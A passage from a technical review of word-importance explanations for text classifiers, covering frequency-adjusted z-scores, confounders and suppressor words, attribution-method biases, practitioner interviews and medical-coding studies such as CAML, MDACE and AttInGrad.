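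Their own method divides the difference between the groups by its likely error. It also adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both groups, in proportion to the word's frequency in general speech. If a word occurs y_A times among n_A words in group A and y_B times among n_B words in group B, and the method adds a occurrences of it and a₀ of all words together, then

δ = log[(y_A + a) / (n_A + a₀ − y_A − a)] − log[(y_B + a) / (n_B + a₀ − y_B − a)]

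z = δ / √[1 / (y_A + a) + 1 / (y_B + a)]

The first line is the difference in log-odds. The imaginary occurrences pull this difference towards zero, so a word needs many real occurrences to have a large one.

This example uses invented counts for 100,000 words of pneumonia notes and 100,000 words of other notes. For the last column, the method adds another 100,000 imaginary words to each group, including 6,000 occurrences of "the", 20 of "consolidation" and 10 of "Tuesday".

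| Word | Pneumonia notes | Other notes | Difference | Ratio | z, nothing added | z, words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6,200 | 6,000 | 200 | 1.03 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| consolidation | 200 | 40 | 160 | 5 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Tuesday | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Ranking by difference puts "the" first, and ranking by ratio puts "Tuesday" first. The z-score ranks "consolidation" far above both words. In the Senate speeches, "the", "of" and "not" were still among the leading Republican words when the researchers calculated z-scores with hardly any added words. With realistic numbers of added words, "alive", "infant" and "brutal" were among the replacements.

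A similar choice arises for a trained classifier. Horn and colleagues warn that a list of its largest weights can be misleading, because a word with a large weight may occur in very few documents. They multiply each weight by the word's TF-IDF value and sum the results over all the documents with the label, so that frequency also affects the score. Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023), in *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*, point out that the top words in such lists still occur in only a small share of texts. They suggest that a developer may have to review at least 100 words to cover a dataset reasonably well.

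### Do scoring methods favour frequent words?

The method that calculates the scores can add its own bias. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two transformers on texts in which there was nothing to learn. One set consisted of random sequences of 20 full stops and commas with random labels. The models did no better than chance, but six attribution methods still gave their top scores in patterns that random noise could not explain. With one of the models, plain gradients strongly favoured the first position in the text, while integrated gradients spread the top scores more evenly over positions but gave more of them to full stops than to commas. Some of this may reflect the models, which can respond more to one token than another even when neither helps predict the label. But the methods produced different patterns for the same trained model, so at least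 some of the pattern came from the methods.

Recent studies of real text differ on whether frequent words score high. *DocXEval* (2026) collected the words in the top 1 per cent of scores for a classifier of scanned documents. For one class, "December" and "31" appeared often, alongside more plausible words such as "Company" and "Financial". Many companies close their accounts on 31 December, which may explain why the date was associated with the label. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) examined frequent function words and frequent legal terms in legal texts and found that the great majority of scores were close to zero. One exception was "v", as in the names of court cases, which often had a clearly negative score. A frequent word does not automatically get a high score, but a classifier has more opportunity to learn to associate it with a label.

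*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested for frequency bias more directly, in reward models, which score chatbot responses. When the prompt asked for the best thing, more frequent words got higher scores in all ten models. But positive words are also more frequent in English, and controlling for sentiment left the effect significant in only two models. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the same control raised the number of models with a significant effect from seven to eight. Frequency seems to matter in some of these models, but much of the original effect for the "best" prompt probably came from sentiment.

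Scores can also be biased toward words that are hard to predict. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) studied the training data of a language model, not a classifier. It took models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice and scored each token of that advice by how much fine-tuning had raised its log probability. The scores had a correlation of 0.68 with surprisal, which is minus the token's log probability before fine-tuning. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of the score. A probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot rise by more than the surprisal, and a token that was already predictable cannot score high.

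Masud and Parvez wanted to show that words that express excessive certainty, such as "completely" and "safe", scored high. To account for surprisal, they divided the tokens into five bands of surprisal and compared words only within each band. In a Llama model, these words were still over-represented among the top scores, typically by a factor of 1.86. In a Qwen model, the factor fell to 1.10, so surprisal explained most of the apparent effect. A developer could check a highlighted word such as "ward" in the same way, by comparing it with other words that are about equally common.

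### Words that mark a hospital, an author or a topic

A word can have a strong, statistically solid association with a label and still be useless as a reason for it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 notes from each of two hospitals. The first specialises in lung disease, and 80 per cent of its notes have the pneumonia label, compared with 20 per cent at the second. The word "ward" is part of the first hospital's usual wording and appears in 90 per cent of its notes, whatever the diagnosis, but in only 10 per cent of the second hospital's.

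Of the 1,000 notes with "ward", 900 come from the first hospital and 100 from the second. Of these, 720 and 20 respectively have the label. That is 74 per cent of notes with the word, against 50 per cent in the whole dataset, and the z-statistic is 15.2. Within each hospital, however, notes are equally likely to have the label with or without the word: 80 per cent have it at the first and 20 per cent at the second.

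The hospital is a confounder because it influences both the words in the note and the chance of the label, which creates an association between them. A court, an author or a topic can do the same. Gardner and colleagues note that people who write texts for a dataset may each have habits that go with certain labels. Adding more writers averages out these personal habits, but not habits the writers share, such as using a phrase from the instructions.

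The labelling process can also introduce a confounder. Jalali and colleagues give the example of a company that labels a message as a complaint if it contains certain keywords. Longer messages are more likely to contain one, so length correlates with the label. They also contain more copies of "the" and "and", so a classifier that adds up word counts could learn positive weights for these function words because they indicate length.

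The z-statistic cannot detect a confounder, and ten times as many notes from the same two hospitals would only raise it to 48. A developer needs to know where each text came from and compare texts that are otherwise similar. Monroe and colleagues did this when they studied how men and women in the Senate spoke about abortion. More of the women were Democrats, so they compared men and women within the Democratic party to avoid confusing gender with party. The main difference they found was between speaking of a "woman" and of a "mother". Jalali and colleagues used reviews of restaurants, hotels and beauty businesses, and chose equal numbers of complaints and other reviews within each topic so that topic alone could not predict the label.

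Such checks require a record of the confounder. If nobody recorded which hospital each note came from, a developer may find "ward" suspicious but can't compare notes between hospitals.

### Words that correct for other words

Some highlighted words have no association with the label at all. Suppose some notes include a printed line that asks about the pneumonia vaccine, and that patients with and without pneumonia are equally likely to have this line in their notes. It adds one "pneumonia" and one "vaccine" to the note, whatever the answer. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia also writes "pneumonia" once. If all four combinations are equally common, the counts are:

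| Diagnosis | Printed line | Count of "pneumonia" | Count of "vaccine" | First count minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A classifier given only the count of "pneumonia" is right 75 per cent of the time, because a count of 1 is ambiguous. One given only the count of "vaccine" is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. With both counts, a linear classifier can subtract the "vaccine" count from the "pneumonia" count and always be right. Its weights are 1 for "pneumonia" and −1 for "vaccine", so the two words look equally important. Yet exactly half the notes with "vaccine" have the label, so that word's PMI and z-statistic are both zero.

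"Vaccine" is a suppressor, an input that improves predictions only by removing irrelevant variation from another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the general form. Let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where the label depends only on the signal s, and d is a disturbance unrelated to it. The best linear model computes x₁ − x₂ = s. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more realistic version in which x₁ and x₂ contain random noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best weights then have the ratio

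w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

If the noise in x₁ varies much more than the noise in x₂, the suppressor can have a far larger weight than the only input with information about the label.

A clinician who sees "vaccine" marked as evidence against pneumonia might be satisfied, since vaccination does protect people, but the classifier learned only to discount a printed word and nothing about vaccination. More often, a suppressor looks odd. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. An expert who knows that age does not affect the disease might wrongly reject the model.

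Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should mark an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They call this minimum requirement the statistical association property. LIME, integrated gradients and plain gradients all fail it when there are suppressors. So does SHAP, although the result for its underlying formula can depend on how absent inputs are treated. A simple alternative is to score each input by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. This method meets the requirement in the linear case that Wilming and colleagues studied. In the vaccine example, it gives "pneumonia" a score of 0.25 and "vaccine" a score of 0.

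A developer could reply that the ordinary scores are correct, because the classifier does subtract the count of "vaccine". Deleting that word from a note with the printed line and no diagnosis changes the prediction from no pneumonia to pneumonia. But the hospital would never produce such a note. If it removed the whole line from its form, both words would disappear and the prediction would stay the same. Haufe and colleagues use cases like this to question what it means for a model to "use" an input. The ordinary scores describe the formula correctly, but they mislead anyone who reads them as a list of words that are associated with the label.

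A suppressor also behaves differently from a confounder when the data change. The association between "ward" and pneumonia may vanish at a third hospital, and the classifier would then lose its accuracy. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model that has learned to remove unwanted variation need not get worse on data without the suppressor. At a hospital that does not print the vaccine line, the classifier is still always right because the count of "pneumonia" is enough. It would make mistakes at a hospital whose doctors mention vaccines for other reasons.

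### A test with known answers

With real text, it is hard to tell how many highlighted words are suppressors or spurious cues, because nobody knows which words should be highlighted. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset where the correct words are known. It contains 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries, each written in a female, a male and a non-binary version, and the classifier has to identify the version. "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" differs from the male version only in "she" and "her", so only those words can be associated with the label.

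The team trained several versions of BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of other text. For each highlight, they calculated the gendered words' share of the total score. In the harder of two tasks, where only the words for the subject of the sentence changed, this share was below a quarter for most methods. Integrated gradients did best on the BERT models, but no method applied to them matched a baseline that ignores the model and scores words by their covariance with the label. In one female sentence, the same method gave high importance to "she" in one version of BERT and to the name "Bella" in another, although "Bella" appears in all three versions of the sentence.

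These figures make highlights look somewhat worse than they are. Small scores on many irrelevant words add up, so the share can be low even when "she" has the strongest colour. The task also suits the covariance baseline, because the relation between words and labels is almost linear. The test also cannot show whether a misplaced score comes from a suppressor, the scoring method or something BERT learned earlier.

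Comparing versions of BERT suggests that the embeddings contribute to these high scores. When the team trained only the final layer and kept the original embeddings, the classifier was 98.7 per cent accurate on the easier task. When they also retrained or adjusted the embeddings, accuracy rose only to 99.8 per cent, but the highlights fell more on the gendered words. A small model trained only on these balanced sentences had even better highlights with almost every method. The original embeddings probably contained associations between gender and other words, such as those for traditional roles, and some of these appeared in the highlights even though they were useless for the task.

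### Sorting highlighted words

Repetition and frequency can raise any word's score, whatever its relation to the label, so the highlight alone is not enough to sort words by that relation. The training data show whether a word is associated with the label by itself, which separates suppressors from the rest. Texts from another hospital, or a record of where each text came from, can expose a spurious cue. A correlate is associated with the label for a lasting reason but is not itself evidence for it. For example, pneumonia notes often mention an antibiotic because a doctor had already made the diagnosis. Telling a correlate from evidence takes medical knowledge. A word's category can also differ between datasets.

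| Kind of word | Goes with the label by itself? | Likely to hold at another hospital? | Example for the label "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Yes | Yes | "consolidation", a finding in the lung that pneumonia can cause |
| Correlate | Yes | Yes, while medical practice stays the same | "amoxicillin", an antibiotic that doctors prescribe after the diagnosis |
| Spurious cue | Yes, in the available data | No | "ward", part of the usual wording at a hospital with many pneumonia patients |
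| Suppressor | No | Yes, unless the word has other uses there | "vaccine", which lets the classifier discount a printed "pneumonia" |

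## Why do these highlights satisfy the people who build the model?

A developer can use a highlighted word without knowing whether it is evidence, a correlate, a spurious cue or a suppressor. Early in a project, the developer mainly wants to know whether the classifier has learned anything related to the label, and where it is likely to fail. If the top words for pneumonia are "consolidation", "cough" and "ward", the program has probably matched the right notes to the right labels. If they are "the", a formatting code and a clerk's name, something has gone wrong.

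A developer can also misread a highlight without serious consequences. If she suspects that the classifier is wrongly relying on the word "ward", she can delete it from the training notes, retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy on notes from another hospital. If she was mistaken, she has lost an afternoon. A clinician who misreads a highlight has a patient waiting and usually can't run that experiment.

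### Repairing a classifier by its words

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) tested whether people can improve a classifier by looking at the words it responds to. They used convolutional neural networks, which scan a text for short phrases. Each network calculated 30 numbers, called features, from a text, with ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. Each feature took its value from the phrase that matched it best. The networks used pretrained word embeddings, which stayed fixed during training.

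For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that had activated it, with stronger phrases in larger type. One cloud included "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Ten crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, then judged which label the cloud suggested. If the majority did not choose the label that the feature supported in the classifier, the researchers disabled the feature. They did this by adding a table of switches, Q, to the classifier's final step:

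p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f is the list of 30 feature values, W holds the weight of each feature for each label, and b holds a constant for each label. The softmax function converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Q has the same size as W, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Every entry of Q starts as 1, and disabling a feature changes its column to zeros. The researchers then retrained the final step on the original texts so that it could adjust to the missing features.

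A preliminary experiment tested whether the workers' ratings reflected how useful the features were. The researchers trained classifiers on very few texts (500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews), so that some features would be useful and others would not. They ranked the features by the workers' ratings and disabled them ten at a time. Accuracy fell most when they disabled the ten best-rated features. Disabling the ten worst-rated features slightly improved the restaurant classifier and slightly harmed the product classifier. The workers, who knew nothing about the network, could therefore tell roughly which features were useful.

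The second experiment examined gender bias, using one set of classifiers that read short biographies and decided whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse. They often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled about 11 of the 30 features. A measure of how unevenly the classifiers mistook surgeons for nurses across genders fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for nurses mistaken for surgeons fell from 0.338 to 0.149. Some features that combined gender with occupation remained, such as one that responded to "his surgical expertise", because most workers considered them relevant to the job. When a single annotator removed every feature with prominent gendered words, the bias fell further. Macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight, fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

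The same procedure failed on abusive language, where the workers' choices increased the gender bias on both the original data and a second dataset. Many of the remaining features responded to abusive phrases that mentioned women, such as "these girls are terrible". The annotator's stricter rule disabled 18 features and reduced most of the bias measures, but it lowered macro F1 on the original data by 4 per cent.

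In the third experiment, the researchers tested classifiers on texts from a different source. One task was to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using the same collection as scikit-learn's tutorial, where "keith" was among the top words for atheism. "Keith" turned up again, along with "Gregg" and "Schneider". After the researchers disabled about 14 features, macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same collection, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion, where the names had not helped.

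In another task, classifiers learned to predict whether clothing reviews were positive. The workers rejected six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which parents often use when reporting that a child loves the product. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe these features as correlated with the label but not the reason for it. Disabling them improved the average result on reviews of music, restaurants and mixed products, though by less than in the religion task.

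These results are good evidence that looking at words can help repair a classifier, provided someone measures the outcome afterwards. Without measuring it, the researchers would not have known that the repair had made the abuse classifiers more biased. The tasks also required no special knowledge. A crowd worker knows that a name is no sign of atheism, but may not know whether "infiltrate" is a sign of pneumonia. The method also takes more work as models grow. These networks had 30 features, while the standard version of BERT has 768.

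### What developers say about their tools

Professional developers describe similar uses. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people from 20 companies about models for text, images and other data. They divide the people around a model into builders, who develop it; breakers, who know the subject or the business and look for faults; and consumers, who use its output. Builders often ranked features by importance to check that a model was plausible. The head of one consultancy said that the strongest features are usually banal and that new information tends to start around the fifth or sixth. An obvious word at the top of the list reassures a developer like this, who can then investigate the words below it.

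The builders did have criticisms. A data scientist in banking complained that LIME gave very different results from run to run. He found SHAP more consistent but would not say that this was good enough. A builder can see that the model relies on a feature, but Hong and colleagues add that it may take a domain expert to recognize that the correlation is irrelevant.

Dhanorkar and colleagues heard much the same in 30 interviews at the technology company. Developers wanted to see a model's inner workings so they could form hypotheses about why it worked, or compare its results after the data had changed. One researcher demonstrated a tool for finding the part of a language model that caused unwanted behaviour, so that he could remove it and retrain the model. Several developers also expressed what a model had learned as explicit linguistic rules. The developers and many of the subject experts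 who worked closely with them could follow these rules, but other colleagues found them far too detailed.

Explanations that worked for developers often had to change before anyone else could use them. A product manager recalled showing business users a chart of LIME scores with a percentage. The users found it confusing, partly because the numbers did not add up to the model's confidence, and asked for a summary in words. LIME's weights only approximate the classifier, so they need not add up to its probability. A developer who knows this can ignore the mismatch, but a business user can reasonably take it for an error.

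Another researcher was working with doctors and academics to classify medical documents. Her team first explained the model with a diagram and equations, but after a few weeks switched to examples and a general description of how it worked. The experts also asked about the public medical data the team had used to train the model. They wanted to judge whether the model would suit their own records, and a highlight on one document doesn't show that. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed only employees of the company, so these accounts of what confused clients and doctors come second-hand from developers and managers.

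*Situated Accountability* (Henriksen, Enni and Bechmann, 2021) describes a Scandinavian company of about 30 people that built neural networks to predict illness from health records. Henriksen observed its work between late 2018 and early 2020 and conducted more than 20 interviews. At first, the developers intended to show clinicians an explanation with each prediction, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the network's output among the inputs by working backwards one layer at a time. By the end of the study, the developers valued it mainly for debugging and for deciding which inputs to include in training, and had lost much of their faith in it as a tool for clinicians.

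Their chief engineer gave a technical reason. If pulse and blood pressure always rise and fall together in the training data, the model can rely almost entirely on one and predict just as well. The explanation would correctly show that the other had little influence, although the two might matter equally to the patient's condition. The engineer described the result as the model's own image of a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

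The same problem occurs in text. If "fever" and "temperature" always appear in the same notes, a classifier could give "fever" a weight of 2 and "temperature" a weight of 0, or give each a weight of 1, and make the same predictions on those notes. The first version would highlight only "fever", while the second would highlight both words. A developer may be content with either, and may drop "temperature" to simplify the model. A clinician who sees the first highlight could wrongly conclude that the patient's temperature was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

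The firm also had practical reasons. Its observations in clinics suggested that on-screen explanations would give staff more to read and use up the time the system was meant to save. The firm was also moving from software that suggests a diagnosis to small services that, for example, automatically order tests for a likely diagnosis. Its director thought doctors would not need explanations for these. Because the firm lost faith in explanations while it was changing its product, it is hard to tell how much of that loss was due to the explanations themselves.

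Developers can also find the tools difficult. In *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical problems with these methods, including difficulty formulating the question they wanted to investigate. After showing early design ideas to seven practitioners, the team concluded that even self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching as they work.

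More recent interviews suggest that many users are dissatisfied. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from industry and universities who had used LIME, SHAP or both. Eleven said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The methods may still be useful for debugging, because only some of the 15 gave that as a goal, while most wanted to justify a model's output or win the trust of users and clients. The sample is also small, and the result isn't broken down by goal.

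Highlights can stop satisfying developers who don't know the subject of the text. In one case from these interviews, an engineer tried to interpret explanations of a model's decisions on medical texts but lacked the medical knowledge to do it. The engineer could presumably have spotted a stray email address in the highlights, but needed that knowledge to decide whether a medical term belonged there. Dhaini and colleagues warn that people may disregard explanations they lack the knowledge to understand.

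Explanations can also help developers through their effect on colleagues. The banking data scientist whom Hong and colleagues interviewed used plots to win over his company's auditors, who then gave his team more freedom in choosing models. A few other interviewees implied that merely having an explanation comforted people because it suggested the team had been careful. A highlight can provide that comfort even if nobody checks what it shows.

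### Reasons made up to fit the chart

People are good at finding a reason for whatever a chart shows. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The data was not text but US census details such as age and occupation. Some participants used SHAP. Others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each input, so a chart can show each score directly.

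The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the real ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values. The model learned to associate being 38 with a high income, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

The team watched 11 data scientists explore the model and asked them questions that touched on six such problems. Four of the 11 questioned the spike. Only one noticed that the same kind of employer appeared under three names, "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or doubt. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One did not know why age 38 should matter but accepted it because "the explanation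 clearly shows it".

The chart correctly showed that the model treated 38 as a sign of high income. The participant's mistake was to accept this as a fact about incomes instead of suspecting the data. A developer could make the same mistake with "ward" by reasoning that people with pneumonia are often ill enough to be in hospital. That is true, so the highlight looks sensible, but the developer would not learn that the word came from one hospital's usual wording.

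Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half of them saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the model or the tool, and they rated the model about equally ready for use. One participant in this group explained that a married, white, college-educated person in a full-time private-sector job would have a high income, which "makes actual sense". Another participant, who saw the genuine charts, decided that widowed people probably earn more because they inherit assets.

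Few participants knew what the numbers meant. For the chart that explains a single prediction, the closest equivalent of a word highlight, 5.6 per cent accurately described the score on its axis. Another 16.4 per cent gave a partly accurate description, and 54.6 per cent did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the data's labels or the model's predictions. Even so, about two-thirds of all participants considered the model more ready than not for deployment.

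People who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and to be less willing to deploy the model. Some participants used the charts as the designers intended, including one who asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" The survey made the task harder than it would be at work, since participants saw ready-made output and could not run their own tests. But the 11 people in the first study had the data and the model to work with, and most of them still missed most of the problems.

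Numerical scores may be part of the appeal. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI judged different explanations of an AI system's actions. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, but for different reasons. People with an AI background tended to associate numbers with logical reasoning that they could use to diagnose the system, even when they could not tell what the numbers meant. People without one could take numbers that were hard to understand as a sign of intelligence. Technical training therefore does not prevent developers from trusting a score too readily, and may give them another reason to trust it.

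### Words that look meaningful

Readers can misjudge how important a highlighted word was even when the highlight's scores are accurate. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed highlighted sentences to crowd workers and asked how important each word had been to the model. The colour indicated each word's importance, but irrelevant properties such as word length also influenced the ratings. Using bar charts or adjusting the colours to compensate reduced some of these distortions. The participants were laypeople, so the results do not show how strongly developers are affected.

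People also readily interpret lists of related words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) studied topic models, which group words according to the documents in which they occur together. Researchers commonly named each group, such as "sport" or "finance", from its top words. The team tested whether the groups made sense to other people by taking the top five words of a group, adding an intruder word from elsewhere and asking people to find it. "Apple" is easy to spot among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If people can't agree on the intruder, the group probably has no clear meaning.

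The team compared the results with the usual measure of a topic model's quality, which is how well it predicts the words in unseen documents. Models that predicted better did not have more meaningful groups, and sometimes had less meaningful ones. A developer therefore can't infer from a tidy list that a model predicts well.

The intruder test is a useful check on a developer's imagination, but it tests only whether the words belong together. Most people would quickly pick out "invoice" as the intruder among "ward", "bed", "nurse", "bedside" and "discharge", yet none of the other five words is evidence of pneumonia.

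A model can even produce meaningful-looking features without any training. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for examining language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, each active on only a few tokens. Another language model then reads the passages where a feature is active and writes a description of it. To score the description, the researchers test how well it predicts where else the feature will be active.

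The team applied this procedure to trained transformers and to transformers with random weights, and the descriptions scored similarly well for both. The descriptions of the random networks could still be accurate, because a random network receives real text and turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so a feature can reliably respond to a particular word. But a convincing description of such a feature is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

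A classifier built on word embeddings can create the same illusion, since it gives similar logits to words with similar embeddings. If a developer shuffled the pneumonia labels at random before training, the weights would reflect only chance. The highest-scoring words could still form a neat group, such as hospital furniture or drug names, because the embeddings had already placed those words together. The developer could compare the real list with several lists from shuffled labels to see how much of its neatness comes from the embeddings and how much from the notes about pneumonia.

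## What do doctors, medical coders, lawyers and teachers find missing?

Unlike a developer, an expert who doubts a highlight usually has only the document, the label and the coloured words to judge it by. Much of the research on what experts think of highlights concerns medical coding. A patient's codes determine how much the hospital is paid for the stay. When software suggests a code, a coder still has to find the passage that supports it, which may be two words in a record of thousands. A highlight that leads the coder to those two words is useful even if it explains little about the classifier.

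### One physician and 100 codes

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, introduced CAML, a neural network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries, which hospitals write to sum up a patient's stay. The summaries came from the intensive care units of a single hospital and averaged about 1,500 words and 16 codes each, out of nearly 9,000 possible codes.

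CAML starts from word embeddings and combines each run of ten neighbouring words into a vector. It then calculates attention separately for every code:

α = softmax(Hᵀu), v = α₁h₁ + … + α_N h_N

H contains the vectors h₁ to h_N for the positions in the text, and u is a list of numbers that the network learns for the code. The product Hᵀu is large at positions that resemble what the network has learned to associate with the code. In a text with only two positions, softmax would turn values of 3 and 1 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The network calculates the code's probability from the weighted average v. Because each code has its own u, the same summary can have a different highlight for each code.

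To test these highlights, the team showed a physician 100 codes drawn at random from the network's predictions. For each code he saw four snippets, each from a different method, without knowing which method had produced which. Each snippet contained the four-word phrase that the method ranked as most important, plus five words on either side. He selected all the snippets that he felt adequately explained the code, and he could mark particularly good ones as highly informative.

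One method used CAML's attention, and another used a simpler convolutional network. A third used logistic regression on word counts and chose the phrase whose words had the largest total coefficient. The last searched the summary for the phrase most similar to the code's official description, without using a classifier.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the code's description | 48 | 20 |
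| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Simpler convolutional network | 36 | 13 |

The first column probably includes the second, since later researchers who obtained the ratings compared the first column with the two categories combined. If so, the physician rejected more than half the snippets from every method. Not all of these rejections count against the highlights, because the sample probably included some wrong codes, which no snippet could adequately explain. On average, only 5.5 of CAML's eight most confident codes for a summary were correct.

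The description search's lead of two snippets could easily be chance. The more important result is that the physician liked its snippets about as much as CAML's, although the search had no information about how any classifier worked. His approval therefore shows that a snippet supports the code, but not that the classifier used it. Mullenbach and colleagues add that the search had an unfair advantage, because they left out the roughly 12 per cent of summary and code pairs in which the summary had no words in common with the code's description.

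One of the codes was for systolic heart failure, in which the heart contracts too weakly. The physician gave the top rating to the snippet from logistic regression, which mentioned "systolic dysfunction" and a measurement of how much blood the heart pumps out. He didn't select CAML's passage about a leaking heart valve, which can accompany heart failure but doesn't show how strongly the heart contracts. He also didn't select the description search's passage, where the word "systolic" appeared in a statement that the pressure in an artery was normal.

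These ratings come from one physician, and other researchers found them hard to reuse. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) wanted to compare a new method with CAML. They obtained the physician's ratings, but the record of which method had produced each snippet was lost, so they retrained or rebuilt the models and assumed that each one had produced the rated snippet it now gave the most weight. This raised CAML's score from 46 to 54 and the simpler network's from 36 to 46, and put CAML ahead of the description search.

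Wood-Doughty and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict whether the physician would accept new snippets. It was right 67 per cent of the time, or 61 per cent if it had seen no other snippets from the same case. Since the physician had accepted about 42 per cent of the snippets, a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 58 per cent of the time.

The new method was a set of linear models, one for each code, trained to imitate a variant of CAML. The artificial physician classified 65 of the method's 99 snippets as informative, compared with 48 for the variant. But when the researchers accounted for uncertainty in these judgements, the plausible ranges were 39 to 59 and 34 to 52, which overlap widely. This is weak evidence about what a real clinician would prefer.

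Using a single judge is not unusual in this field. In *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) also consulted one physician when they studied which information models use to predict deaths in intensive care.

### Evidence that medical coders marked

Researchers can ask experts to mark the evidence once and compare all later highlights with those marks, instead of asking them to rate every new method. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) did this with records from the same hospital. Two professional coders marked enough text in 302 patients' charts to justify each code. Two others, who specialise in billing for doctors' services, tried to mark all the evidence in 52 of those charts. The coders often differed at first, and settled their differences by reviewing each other's work. Together they marked about 9,500 passages,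 averaging two words each. According to *Code Like Humans* (2025), MDACE was still the only public dataset that both linked codes to the text supporting them and addressed doubts about the accuracy of the original codes.

Cheng and colleagues compared the coders' marks with highlights from CAML and from a newer network, EffectiveCAN. They trained one version of EffectiveCAN only on the codes and another with an added penalty for attention weights that differed from the coders' marks.

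| Highlights | Share of highlighted words that coders had marked | Share of marked words that the method highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 18% | 28% |
| EffectiveCAN, trained on codes | 40% | 33% |
| EffectiveCAN, trained on codes and marks | 41% | 46% |

The figures are averages of three training runs, and CAML's results varied greatly between runs. The figures also understate how well the highlights match the coders' choices, because a coder who has marked "hypertension" once has no reason to mark it again, so a highlight on a later mention counts as an error. When the team compared words regardless of their position, the figures in the last row rose to 65 and 51 per cent. However, this comparison can count a false match as correct. "Hr" might mean "heart rate" where the coder marked it and "hour" where the classifier did.

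Marks from professional coders are expensive, and every new version of the coding system would need its own. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, therefore tried to get equally good highlights from a network trained only on codes. They had noticed that attention and gradients both often gave poor explanations, but rarely failed on the same words. Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two:

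score of token i = attention on i × length of (embedding of i × gradient at i)

The formula multiplies matching numbers inside the brackets, then takes the length of the resulting vector, which is a single value that is never negative. Suppose "ward" has an attention weight of 0.4 and a gradient value of 0.1, while "consolidation" has 0.3 and 0.5. Attention alone would rank "ward" first. AttInGrad multiplies the two values, which gives 0.04 for "ward" and 0.15 for "consolidation", so it ranks "consolidation" first.

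The researchers also changed the training to make the network rely on fewer words. In one version, they looked for about a tenth of each text's tokens that was enough for the network to predict the same codes. They then trained the network to give the same output from these tokens alone. If a word like "ward" adds little to a prediction, this training should teach the network to ignore it.

With both changes, the highlights overlapped with the coders' marks about as well as those from a network trained on the marks, and they left far fewer codes with no highlight. They were also more faithful, in that they less often missed words the classifier needed for its prediction. Training attention to imitate coders can evidently make highlights look right even when they leave out words the classifier used.

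Edin and colleagues assumed that coders would find a highlight convincing if it overlapped with experts' marks. They also used some of those marks to set the minimum score for highlighting a word, so the method still needs some expert input.

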